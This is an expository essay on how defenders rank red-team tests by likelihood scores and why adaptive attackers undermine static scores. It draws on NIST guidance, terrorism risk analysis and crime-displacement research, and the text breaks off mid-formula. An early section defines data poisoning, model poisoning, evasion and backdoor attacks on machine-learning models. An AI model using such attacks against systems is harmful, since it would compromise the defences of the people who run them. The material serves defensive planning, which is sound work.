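# Adaptive adversaries and the limits of fixed likelihood scores in choosing red-team tests

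## How do likelihood scores decide what a red team tests?

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system as an opponent would, so that the system's owners find its weaknesses before real attackers use them. The practice began in military exercises and later spread to computer security and artificial intelligence. A red team nearly always has more possible attacks than time to try them, so somebody has to decide which to try first.

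Defence programmes often choose what a red team tests by scoring possible attacks. Assessors rate how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do, combine the two ratings, and have the red team test the highest-scoring attacks. A likelihood rating that is set once and not recalculated when the defence changes is a static likelihood score. Critics object that such a score cannot cope with an adaptive adversary, an attacker who chooses or changes his method in response to what he learns about the defence. They argue that the likelihood of an attack by such an adversary depends partly on the defender's own decisions.

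### What there is to attack

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, not from rules a programmer wrote. To build one that recognises objects in pictures, people label many images, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the labels. Engineers then save the parameters in a file and install it on the machine that will run the model on new pictures. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps.

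The standard vocabulary for this comes from a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on the training stage from attacks on the deployment stage. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training samples or their labels so that the model learns incorrect patterns. In model poisoning, the attacker gains control of the model's parameters, for instance as a supplier who slips malicious code into a model before delivery. In evasion, the attacker leaves the deployed model unchanged and alters its input, as when researchers altered stop signs so that a vision system read them as speed limit signs. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and then shows the same pattern to the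 deployed model to trigger the error.

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. This category includes adaptive attacks, which in machine-learning security are attacks designed against the particular defence under test. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can only send it queries. Vassilev and colleagues do not classify attacks by probability, and they decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, since that depends on the use. A red team can take a long list of attacks to try from their work, but it needs another way to decide the order.

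### From ratings to a ranked list

The usual tool for ordering such a list is a likelihood-consequence matrix, a grid that gives a level of risk for each combination of likelihood and impact. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) contains a typical one, with five levels on each side. An attack with high likelihood and high impact is rated high risk. An attack with very high impact is rated only moderate risk if its likelihood is low, and low risk if its likelihood is very low. Organisations can then rank their threats by risk, "with the greatest attention going to high-risk events".

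NIST wrote that guide for managers of information systems in general, and it does not specify what red teams should test. But a red team that takes its assignments from the organisation's list of risks also adopts the order of that list. The guide is old but still in use. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, an overview of the policies and guidance that apply to US military networks, listed it in November 2025. In another 2025 report, NIST again advised organisations to record the likelihood and impact of threats in a register, to help them decide later which to respond to first.

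The grid is a coarse version of a multiplication that nuclear and aerospace engineers do with actual probabilities. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), uses an event tree, a branching diagram of successive events in which every branch has a probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pipe bursts in one year out of 1,000 and that the backup pump then fails to start one time in 100. The path on which both happen has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. The engineers multiply that by the harm at the end of the path, do the same for every other path, and add the results to estimate the total risk.

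For deliberate attacks, analysts often shorten the chain to three factors. This is the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{loss}$$

Risk is the product of three factors: the probability that someone attempts the attack (its likelihood), the probability that the attack succeeds if attempted, and the loss if it succeeds. Multiplying the last two gives the expected damage, which is the defender's average loss per attempt, so risk is likelihood times expected damage. The last two factors describe the system and its owner, while likelihood describes another person's decision. Whether analysts can put a number on that decision at all has been in dispute since they took PRA from engineering into the study of terrorism.

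### How assessors score a hostile act

NIST has assessors estimate likelihood in much the same way. They first judge how likely an adversary is to start the attack, then how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, and combine the two. For accidents and natural disasters, NIST points them to historical evidence and other data. For hostile acts, it has them examine the adversary's intent, capability and targeting (how far the adversary has singled out this organisation).

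In using those three headings, NIST already treats the attacker as someone who makes choices. It does not expect an adversary to start an attack that he knows is beyond his abilities, that he does not expect to achieve his aims, or that targets an organisation he is not pursuing. Assessors score the likelihood that the adversary will start the attack from 0 to 100. A score of 96 or more means that he is almost certain to start it, 80 to 95 is high, 21 to 79 moderate, 5 to 20 low, and anything below 5 very low. NIST explains in a footnote that assessors assign these scores from evidence, experience and judgement, and that the scores are not likelihoods in the statistical sense.

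Assessors have a lot of freedom in setting likelihood scores. NIST says that for advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who keep working at one target) the likelihood can be very uncertain. Organisations may respond by assuming that the attack is certain to come at some point, or that an attack nobody has observed is unlikely. Two careful assessors with the same evidence could therefore put the same attack at opposite ends of the scale. Before scoring likelihood, assessors also grade each attack by who has seen it, from "confirmed" if the organisation itself has met it down to "possible" if a somewhat credible source has described it, and they can drop whatever falls below a cut-off they choose. They may therefore drop a new kind of attack without ever scoring its likelihood.

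NIST also allows several rules for combining the two likelihoods. Under one of them, an organisation assumes that adversaries will start any attack that could do harm, and ranks attacks only by their chance of success and their impact. This ranking doesn't use the score that critics object to, which rates how likely an adversary is to choose an attack. NIST does not recommend this rule over the others.

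The guidance does address adaptation. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for the way adversaries respond to the safeguards they perceive. They may delay, pick a less protected target, put more resources into the attack, or change the weapon or the route. All of these except adding resources are what other fields call displacement, an attacker's move to another target, method or time after a defender has closed one option. NIST adds that sophisticated attackers tend towards the path of least resistance and that their responses "are not always predictable". Assessors' written reasons for an attack's score are supposed to allow for deterrence and threat shifting.

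NIST gives no rule for turning threat shifting into numbers, so assessors cannot look up how far one attack's score should rise when the defender closes off another. Nor does NIST require a new score at that moment. It warns that any assessment is valid only for a time, and it asks organisations to monitor the factors behind their scores and to update them. But organisations "determine the frequency and the circumstances" of the updates and define which changes are significant enough to reopen the assessment. Assessors should take account of planned safeguards as well as existing ones, so a careful team could rescore every attack for each defence it is considering, but a less careful team could keep the same scores for years and still be following the guide.

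Guidance specific to AI covers likelihood in less detail. The main US military document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), draws its threats largely from ATLAS, a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE. ATLAS entries come from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The guide sorts the threats by phase of the system's life and matches each phase with security measures. For systems in use, it lists 23 entries, including evasion, denial of service and theft of intellectual property. It does not rank them or provide a scale for their likelihood, and it leaves the choice of measures to the people responsible for each system. "Risk assessment" is itself one of the measures, so the scoring follows other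 rules or the organisation's own.

The Department of Defense is somewhat firmer than NIST about what should happen after a fix. When administrators have repaired serious findings from a scan, engineers need to retest the model, but the stated purpose is to make sure that the repair has not harmed the model's operation. A change in the system's risk posture should lead to a new authorisation, although the official in charge has the final say, and the security team must review its measures at least once a year. Any of these steps could prompt assessors to reconsider likelihood, but the department does not tell them to ask whether repairing one weakness has made another more attractive to attackers.

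Two other initiatives from the same department suggest a move towards more measurement. The Department of Defense's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk* includes a way to quantify the overall risk of an AI capability. In September 2025, under its new name, the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase scheme for managing cybersecurity risk that includes continuous monitoring. Monitoring can reveal a change in attackers' methods only after it has begun, but a red team has to choose its tests before then.

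### A drone classifier and three attacks

A small example makes the arithmetic of a static ranking visible. All its numbers are invented. A military unit uses a classifier, a model that sorts what it sees into categories, to find vehicles in video from drones. The red team has three attacks in view:

- **Attack A** is a camouflage pattern that the opponent paints on his vehicles so that the classifier misses them. It is an evasion attack on the model in use.
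- **Attack B** is poisoned training labels. Someone with access to the training images marks vehicles as background, and the model learns to ignore them.
- **Attack C** is a tampered model update, in which the opponent alters the model file on its way to the drones.

Each has a counterpart in the Department of Defense's tables. The unit's assessors have estimated, in arbitrary units, the expected damage of each attack if the opponent attempts it and nobody has tested for it. They have also given each attack a likelihood score. The three likelihoods add up to 1 because the assessors assume that the opponent will make exactly one of these attacks.

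| Attack | Expected damage if attempted and untested | Likelihood score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: camouflage pattern | 6 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| B: poisoned training labels | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C: tampered model update | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before any testing, the total risk is 5.6. The red team's budget is enough to test one attack fully, or several in part. Write $t_A$ for the share of a full test that attack A receives, and likewise for B and C, so that the three shares add up to at most 1. Testing a share $t$ of an attack removes the same share of its expected damage, because engineers fix what the red team finds. The risk that remains is

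$$4.2\,(1 - t_A) + 1.0\,(1 - t_B) + 0.4\,(1 - t_C).$$

This example makes testing look more effective than it is. Real red teams miss things, some repairs fail, and the last tenth of a weakness may take longer to find than the first. The example also assumes that a repair for one attack does nothing against the others. These simplifications keep the focus on which test to choose.

With the likelihoods fixed, a full test of A removes 4.2 units of risk, compared with 1.0 for B and 0.4 for C. Any part of the budget spent on B or C would therefore remove more risk if spent on A. Splitting the budget equally between A and B leaves a risk of 3.0, and splitting it equally among all three leaves about 3.7. Under the ranking, the whole budget goes to A, and the predicted remaining risk is 1.4.

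Almost all of A's lead comes from its likelihood score. A's expected damage is one and a half times C's, but its likelihood is seven times C's. Yet the scores are not extreme. On NIST's scale, 70 is moderate, and 20 and 10 are low. A would also stay first if the assessors had overrated its likelihood by a fair amount. If the probability taken from A went to B and C in their present ratio of two to one, A would keep first place until its likelihood fell to about 0.36, roughly half the original figure. A defender who worries only about imprecise estimates therefore has little reason to change the plan.

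The predicted 1.4 is the sum of 1.0 from B and 0.4 from C, neither of which the red team has tested. Attack A, the camouflage, contributes nothing because the repair has made it useless, but the forecast still has the opponent choosing it seven times in ten.

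## Why would an attack's likelihood depend on the defence?

An opponent who learns that his camouflage no longer fools the classifier has little reason to keep painting it on his vehicles. He may poison the training labels instead, tamper with a model update, or give up. The assessors' 70% estimate was for how likely he was to choose camouflage against the unrepaired classifier.

### The premises

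The argument that likelihood depends on the defence needs four premises:

1. The attacker has several options and picks among them by what he expects to gain.
2. A defence changes what he can expect from at least one of them.
3. He learns enough about the defence to notice the change.
4. He can afford to switch.

If all four hold, an attack can be likely under one defence and unlikely under another, so assessors have to state its likelihood for a particular defence. Write $P(i \mid d)$ for the probability that the attacker chooses attack $i$ when defence $d$ is in place, and $D_i(d)$ for the expected damage of that attack under the same defence. The total risk is

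$$R(d) = \sum_i P(i \mid d)\, D_i(d).$$

Assessors who use a static likelihood score keep $P(i \mid d_0)$ in this sum, where $d_0$ is the defence that existed on the day they did the scoring. The true change in risk when the defender moves from $d_0$ to $d$ has two parts:

$$R(d) - R(d_0) = \underbrace{\sum_i P(i \mid d_0)\,[D_i(d) - D_i(d_0)]}_{\text{same choices, less damage}} + \underbrace{\sum_i [P(i \mid d) - P(i \mid d_0)]\, D_i(d)}_{\text{changed choices}}$$

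A static ranking counts only the part labelled "same choices". For a full test of the camouflage attack, that part is the 4.2 units of risk that the red team expected to remove, leaving a forecast of 1.4. If the opponent instead drops the camouflage and chooses between the other two attacks in the assessors' ratio of two to one, his changed choices add back about 3.3 units, and the remaining risk is 4.7. If he always chooses the most damaging option left, it is 5.0.

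Any of the premises can fail. In the first premise, "gain" means whatever the attacker wants, whether deaths, money, publicity or simply getting in, and he may be wrong about how to get it. But someone who attacks out of habit is not choosing by expected gain, and a new defence may not change what he does. Shan and Zhuang (2013) call the usual assumption of a rational or strategic terrorist "limiting", and they model a government dividing its budget when the terrorist may or may not be strategic.

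Whether a defence changes the attacker's expectations depends on what he wants. Extra ambulances near a target matter to an attacker who wants deaths but hardly at all to one who wants a breach. It also depends on what he knows about the defence. Anyone can see a new fence, but nobody outside the unit can see that a model has been retrained, although an opponent may work out that something has changed when his camouflage stops working. Switching methods can also mean giving up a lot of work. An opponent who has spent a year getting an accomplice hired by the company that labels the images will not readily abandon him and switch to painted camouflage. How often real attackers meet all four conditions has to be measured.

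The conditions do hold in *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), which models a defender who spreads resources over several locations and an attacker who then picks one. In the draft, the attacker sees the allocation but the defender does not know the attacker's preferences, and putting more resources into one location raises the likelihood of an attack on the others. The defender sometimes does best to leave a location more vulnerable than necessary, even when making it safer would cost nothing, because the weakness affects where the attacker goes. If likelihoods were fixed, the defender would never have a reason to turn down a free improvement.

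To steer an attacker like this, the defender needs a fair idea of what he values. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, describe what can happen when a government guesses wrong and the attacker moves second. If the attacker values the targets much less than the government believes, the government may suffer more damage because it left the low-valued targets undefended. If he values them much more, the government may waste money defending the high-valued ones.

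### A stronger claim that usually fails

When a defender fixes one weakness, an attacker moves to the best attack he has left, whatever likelihood score the defender gave it. In the drone example, once engineers have repaired the camouflage weakness, an opponent who wants to do damage turns to the poisoned labels, which are worth 5 units to him. He passes over the tampered model update, which the assessors rated least likely at 0.1, because it is worth only 4.

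Assessors often have good reasons for a low score, and many of those reasons still hold after the defender fixes a different weakness. The attack may need access that the opponent can't get, take more resources than it is worth to him, or do very little harm. For example, he could try to confuse the classifier by repainting a hillside. Assessors would score that close to zero, and fixing the camouflage weakness would not make it more sensible.

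Acting on the stronger claim can also increase the damage. A red team that believed it would reverse the ranking and spend its whole budget on the tampered update. The camouflage would still work, and the opponent could use it to do the full 6 units of damage. Following the ordinary ranking would have limited him to 5.

The stronger claim can still be true of particular attackers, but only if the defender neglects the attacks he rates unlikely, the neglect makes them much easier, and the attacker knows or guesses that they are neglected.

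### Three attackers and one ranking

How an attacker responds to a ranking depends on his decision rule. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) works through three such rules. Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and Tony Cox, a risk consultant, were arguing against analysts who treated the probability of a terrorist attack much like that of an earthquake or an equipment failure.

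In the first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, based on how hard each would be to carry out. An attacker who understands the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed, so he chooses the middle one. The ranking is self-defeating because the attacks at the top now have a probability of zero. The experts can't fix it by moving the middle attack to first place, because another attack then becomes the middle one and he chooses that instead.

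Brown and Cox invented this attacker to show how forecasts can fail, but even he does not choose the least likely attack. An analyst who knew his rule could publish a list, privately forecast that he would choose its third item, and be right every time. The problem arises when the analyst uses the same list both as the forecast and as the information the attacker reacts to.

Another attacker doesn't know which attacks will work, so he attempts whichever one the defender's experts rank as most likely to succeed once all the defences are in place. This makes their ranking self-fulfilling. Brown and Cox point out that a random number generator would do just as well as the experts. A good forecasting record against such an attacker would therefore not be evidence that the forecasters knew anything.

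Their remaining attacker waits to strike until his chance of success, which changes from day to day, reaches some threshold $p$. Suppose that on any given day the chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Against the same target, an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average and then succeeds 75% of the time, while one with a threshold of 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The probability of success given an attack, which is the middle factor of the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula, therefore depends here on the attacker's patience as well as on the system. Brown and Cox call a risk estimate that leaves out $p$ "underdetermined".

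The patient attacker can also use the defender's estimates. In a variation, he reads the published estimate of vulnerability as a ceiling, treats every value below it as equally likely, and sets the threshold that triggers his attack at half the ceiling.

These are toy examples, and Brown and Cox offer no evidence that real terrorists follow any of the three rules. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), they reply to a critic that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, and their examples do refute the view that a defender can always treat an attacker's choice like a pump failure. But the examples don't show how often the difference is large enough to change a decision.

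### Can any published forecast be right?

Social scientists have known for about a century that forecasts can defeat themselves. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that an accurate public forecast can still exist. For example, if publishing a probability $p$ for an attack makes its real probability $1 - p$, because the defender prepares and the attacker stays away, only a forecast of 50% will be accurate.

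This solution requires the attacker to respond smoothly to the published figure. If he attacks whenever the figure is below 50% and never when it is 50% or more, no single number is right. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around this by choosing at random among several forecasts. She could publish 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The attacker strikes only when she publishes 49%, so attacks happen half the time, and her figures are accurate when rounded to 50%.

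These forecasts are also useless for planning, because the rounded forecast is the same whether an attack is certain or impossible. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can match outcomes on average in every group one might check and still explain none of the variation in them. So Brown and Cox overstate the difficulty if they mean that nobody can produce an accurate public forecast of an opponent's behaviour, but accuracy in this sense may not help a defender much. Defenders may also be unable to achieve it in practice. Perdomo's method learns from many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, and it relies on people reacting to a given forecast in the same way throughout. Few defenders see enough serious attacks for that, and an attacker who learns will change how he reacts. The study of how forecasts affect the outcomes they predict is called performative prediction, and a survey of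 the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), treats adversarial attacks on machine-learning models as one example.

### What if the scores are secret?

A defender's actions may reveal his likelihood scores even if he keeps them secret. If guards appear at one port and not at another, an observer can guess which port the defender is worried about. Secrecy, which most organisations would maintain, does stop attackers who would need to see the ranking to choose an attack from its middle or top.

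In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) studies a defender who knows which of his sites are weak and must spend his budget before the attacker, who doesn't know, chooses a target. Extra spending on a weak site makes it safer but may also reveal that it is weak. As Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) explain, Powell found an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own) in which the defender hides which sites are weak by ignoring vulnerability when he allocates his budget.

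Brown and Cox give a different answer, which applies even if the attacker knows nothing about the defender's scores. He can still learn more about his own plans before acting on them.

In their example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the toll to 200,000 for either plan. The attacker cares only about success and always takes the plan with the better chance. It seems he will choose B, so the defender should spend the whole budget on defending against B.

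Now suppose the attacker can investigate B before he decides, and learns for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he uses it, and a 40% chance that it would fail, in which case he falls back on A, which works 30% of the time. Without any defence, the expected death toll is 600,000 from B and 120,000 from A. Defending only against B prevents 90% of the deaths from B and none from A, which saves 540,000 lives in expectation. Splitting the defence prevents 80% of the deaths from each, which saves 576,000. A defender who trusts the simple forecast and defends only against B therefore loses 36,000 more lives in expectation, even though his percentages were right and he kept them secret.

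The advantage of splitting depends on how well a thin defence works. If a successful attack against a thin defence killed 300,000 people instead of 200,000, splitting would save only 504,000 lives, and the defender would do better to concentrate on B. The two options are equally good at 250,000 deaths.

Some of the attacker's research cannot change which attack he chooses. Suppose that investigating B can only move its chance of success from 60% to either 80% or 40%, and that investigating A can only move its chance from 30% to either 35% or 25%. B's lowest possible chance is still higher than A's highest, so he chooses B whatever he finds, and the simple forecast and the defence built on it are both correct. The defender therefore needs to know whether anything the attacker might discover could change his choice, but not everything he might discover.

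In this example, likelihood depends on the attacker's research and not on the defence. The defender's money reduces the number of deaths without changing either plan's chance of success, so an attacker who wants only success ignores it. The example shows that a score based on the defender's information can mislead. Likelihood would depend on the defence if the attacker did no research but could see the defence and wanted to kill as many people as possible. If the defender then spends the whole budget on B, an attempt at B kills 60,000 people on average and an attempt at A kills 300,000, so the attacker switches to A. The simple forecast for this defence was 60,000 deaths, because it treated an attempt at B as certain. If the defender splits the budget, the attacker stays with B and kills 120,000 on average.

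### Planning without a single probability

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out can't settle on one probability for each plan. Brown and Cox list three cases. If the attacker can't learn anything useful, he chooses A with probability 0 and B with probability 1. If he can find out whether B would work, he chooses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. If he can find out whether each plan would work, and prefers A when both would, he chooses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.42. The other 28% of the time, he learns that neither would work and doesn't attack. As far as the defender knows, the probability of A could be 0, 0.3 or 0.4. Brown and Cox call such a range of possible probabilities an uncertainty set.

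They also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research fully, because only then might he decide not to attack. Full research does make an attempt less likely, but it doesn't give the lowest risk of deaths. An attacker who has checked both plans never makes an attempt that fails, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when he can't check anything.

Their advice is to use robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence whose worst expected loss, over all the probabilities in the set, is smallest. Let $q_i$ be the probability that attack $i$ takes place and succeeds, $L_i(d)$ the loss if it does, and $\mathcal{Q}$ the set of possibilities that the defender can't rule out. He then solves

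$$\min_d \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \sum_i q_i\, L_i(d).$$

Brown and Cox's figures give the following expected deaths:

| Defence | No useful research | Research on B | Research on A and B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| All against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The robust choice is to split the defence. If it turns out that the attacker cannot do research, the defender will have accepted 60,000 more expected deaths than he needed to. In return, he avoids the 342,000 he would risk by defending only against B.

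Brown and Cox took the method from engineering and finance, where people use it for quantities that nobody chooses. They cite a survey of it by Bertsimas, David Brown of Duke University, and Caramanis. The later version, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), includes a test of how much performance such caution sacrifices. Bertsimas and his colleagues built portfolios from ten assets, using 300 past monthly returns. When future returns matched the past data exactly, the ordinary method, which relies on known probabilities, beat the better robust methods by at most two or three percentage points in the chance of a loss. When they altered the returns at random by up to 2%, at least one of the robust methods always beat the ordinary one. A hedge of this kind is presumably worth more against an opponent who searches for mistakes, which markets do not do.

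Bertsimas and colleagues write that, as a rough rule, a larger set of possible returns gives the investor a lower expected return and a smaller chance of loss. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) explains that the smallest and largest sets correspond to familiar methods. If the set contains only one probability distribution, the problem is ordinary expected-value planning, which is what a defender with static scores does. If it contains every possible distribution, likelihood no longer matters, and the defender plans for the worst outcome that each defence allows. That amounts to assuming an opponent who sees the defence and does the most harm he can. Between these extremes, someone has to decide which possibilities to include, and a defender who never thought of research on plan B would have left out the case that mattered.

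### Pearl Harbor, Yom Kippur and October 7

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this kind of omission long before Brown and Cox, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a history of how Japan surprised a government that could read its secret codes. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints much of the foreword. Schelling thought the Americans had enough warning in 1941 but analysed it badly. They were so occupied with Japan's seemingly obvious moves that they "neglected to hedge against the choice they actually made".

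Schelling also treated the attack on Pearl Harbor as a response to what the defender had done. He wrote that Japan would have called the attack off if the United States had not provided the target. American forces were in the Pacific partly to deter Japan, and Schelling concluded that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". This goes beyond displacement, because the defender's own deployment attracted the attack.

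Schelling wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". An attack they have never seriously considered looks strange to them, so they rate it unlikely. He was criticising their ratings, not claiming that enemies do the improbable, and he didn't think the raid on Pearl Harbor was especially improbable once Japan had decided on war. NIST's cut-off for unreported attacks could lead raters to make the same mistake.

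Michael Handel, a scholar of military intelligence, came closer to the stronger claim in a 1977 article on the Yom Kippur War, which Egypt and Syria began with a surprise attack on Israel in 1973. He argued that the greater the risk of an operation, "the less likely it seems and the less risky it becomes". A defender who rates an attack as unlikely because it seems too reckless will not prepare for it, which makes the attack less risky and therefore more attractive to his opponent.

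Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, applies the paradox to the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. According to press reports he cites, Israeli intelligence had a copy of the attack plan at least a year earlier, and the military dismissed it as unrealistic. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could break through the border barrier in a few places at most. Hamas broke through in about 30, and the army apparently had no plan for responding to a surprise attack on that scale. Wirtz argues that the officials judged the military balance correctly but made the mistake of asking how Hamas would fare against an army that was alert and expecting the attack.

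The paradox applies to attacks that are hard mainly because the defender is on guard. If an attack is hard for another reason, such as needing a material that the attacker can't obtain, the defender's neglect will not make it much easier. Handel did not make this distinction. In his lecture *Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz criticises Handel for never fully explaining how the attacker's incentive and the victim's blindness are connected. He restates the claim more modestly, saying that the weaker side in a conflict is more likely than the stronger to try operations that depend on surprise.

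A far-fetched plan doesn't always lead to an attack, either. Wirtz notes that Hamas apparently adapted its plan from a similar one by Hezbollah, which had trained for it every year for more than a decade. Israeli officials may have dismissed the Hamas version partly because they saw Hezbollah's as little more than an annual exercise. People who write about surprise mostly study attacks that happened, which makes it easy to forget the wild plans that analysts rightly dismissed.

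Analysts can also be right that a plan is foolish but wrong to conclude that the opponent won't try it. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, most American analysts discounted reports that North Vietnam hoped to set off an uprising in the South, because they could see that southerners would not rise. They were right about that, but North Vietnam attacked anyway. In September 1962 the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba because doing so would be too risky. Nikita Khrushchev sent them even though his own advisers had repeatedly warned him of the danger.

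## How far do real attackers shift when defences change?

The more often attackers switch, the larger the error in a static likelihood score. In the drone example, if the opponent always gives up camouflage for the other two attacks, the remaining risk is 4.7 instead of the forecast 1.4. If he does so only one time in four, the risk is 2.2, and a defender could probably accept that error.

Researchers have looked for switching among terrorists, ordinary criminals and computer hackers, and the amount they find varies a great deal.

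### Hijackers and embassies

The best-known evidence concerns metal detectors, which airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing in January 1973. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) plots international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1990. In the three years after the detectors arrived, aircraft hijackings fell steeply, while kidnappings, sieges and other hostage-taking rose greatly. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler think terrorists switched from hijacking to other kinds of hostage-taking because both can bring ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity.

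A plot alone cannot rule out that kidnapping would have risen anyway. Enders and Sandler had tested for this in 1993, using quarterly counts of attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, and tested whether those numbers shifted when each of six policies came into force. Hijackings fell after the metal detectors were introduced, but kidnappings, sieges and assassinations rose. The US government fortified its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985, which reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, attackers targeted diplomats outside the compounds instead.

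Enders and Sandler also found that the metal detectors reduced attacks on diplomats, though that wasn't their purpose. Some types of attack evidently rise and fall together. A static score is also wrong in that case, but it makes the defender too pessimistic.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalogue of evaluated programmes, takes its estimates of the size of these effects from a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, who combined five studies of airport security in the early 1970s. On average, tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The reviewers found no statistically significant effect on all attacks combined.

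Because the result isn't significant, the total number of attacks may have risen, fallen or stayed the same, so we can't conclude that terrorists replaced every hijacking with another kind of attack. Four of the five studies also used data from 1968 to 1988, so they partly re-examine the same events. Counting attacks also gives a kidnapping the same weight as a hijacking, although Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties. Displacement may therefore have increased total harm even if the number of attacks didn't change.

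Hijackers eventually returned to aircraft as well. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler link a run of hijackings between 1978 and 1981 to ways of getting past the detectors, such as plastic guns. Some people who wanted to reach Cuba carried bottles of supposedly flammable liquid on board and threatened to set themselves alight.

Evidence from after September 11, 2001 gives less support to displacement. The United States strengthened security at home, which gave terrorists who wanted American victims a reason to look for them abroad. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested for that shift and did not find it. They concluded that the new security had a large influence on targets inside and outside the country.

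The same researchers did find that attacks became deadlier. In Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterwards. Leaving out Iraq and Afghanistan cuts the rise from 41 percentage points to 18. The researchers describe the increase as a backlash against prevention, but the United States also fought two wars in those years, and the effects of prevention and war are hard to separate.

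That difficulty affects nearly all research on terrorism. Governments tighten security when attacks are increasing, and they do it everywhere at once, so there is no comparable group of undefended airports. In a summary of the evidence on counter-terrorism, Public Safety Canada reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations.

### Burglars and thieves

Criminologists have more cases to work with, because they have evaluated hundreds of local measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras, often with a nearby area for comparison. The largest review of displacement in these evaluations is Guerette and Bowers (2009). According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they started with more than 200 evaluations and found 102 with some information about displacement. Those contained 574 separate checks, for instance of whether burglary rose in the next neighbourhood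 or whether thieves switched to stealing something else.

Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Where displacement did occur, on average less crime moved than was prevented. Evaluations of measures covering larger areas have also found that displacement is uncommon.

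The 26% is the share of checks that two reviewers judged "consistent with" displacement, not the share of criminals who switch. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the results as a general guide. An evaluator who looks only at the surrounding streets will also miss a burglar who takes up online fraud. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the common belief that crime always moves elsewhere.

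The four premises of the argument for adaptation suggest why attackers often don't adapt as it predicts. A thief who takes a bicycle because it is unlocked may not be comparing it with other targets, so if someone locks it he goes home. Another thief may notice new cameras on one street and avoid the whole district because he doesn't know where they end, so he is responding to a larger defence than actually exists.

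### Hackers who avoid work

Computer attacks leave far more records. An attacker usually gets into a system with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or flaw, in the system's software. Much security advice assumes that somebody will eventually exploit any serious vulnerability.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that this is wrong for mass attackers, who go after large numbers of computers and don't much care whose they are. Writing a reliable exploit is expensive, and continuing to use an old one costs almost nothing. An attacker should therefore keep his old exploit until it no longer earns enough, which can take a long time because owners are slow to repair their systems. In the model, he waits for a time

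$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,\Delta\theta\,N\right)$$

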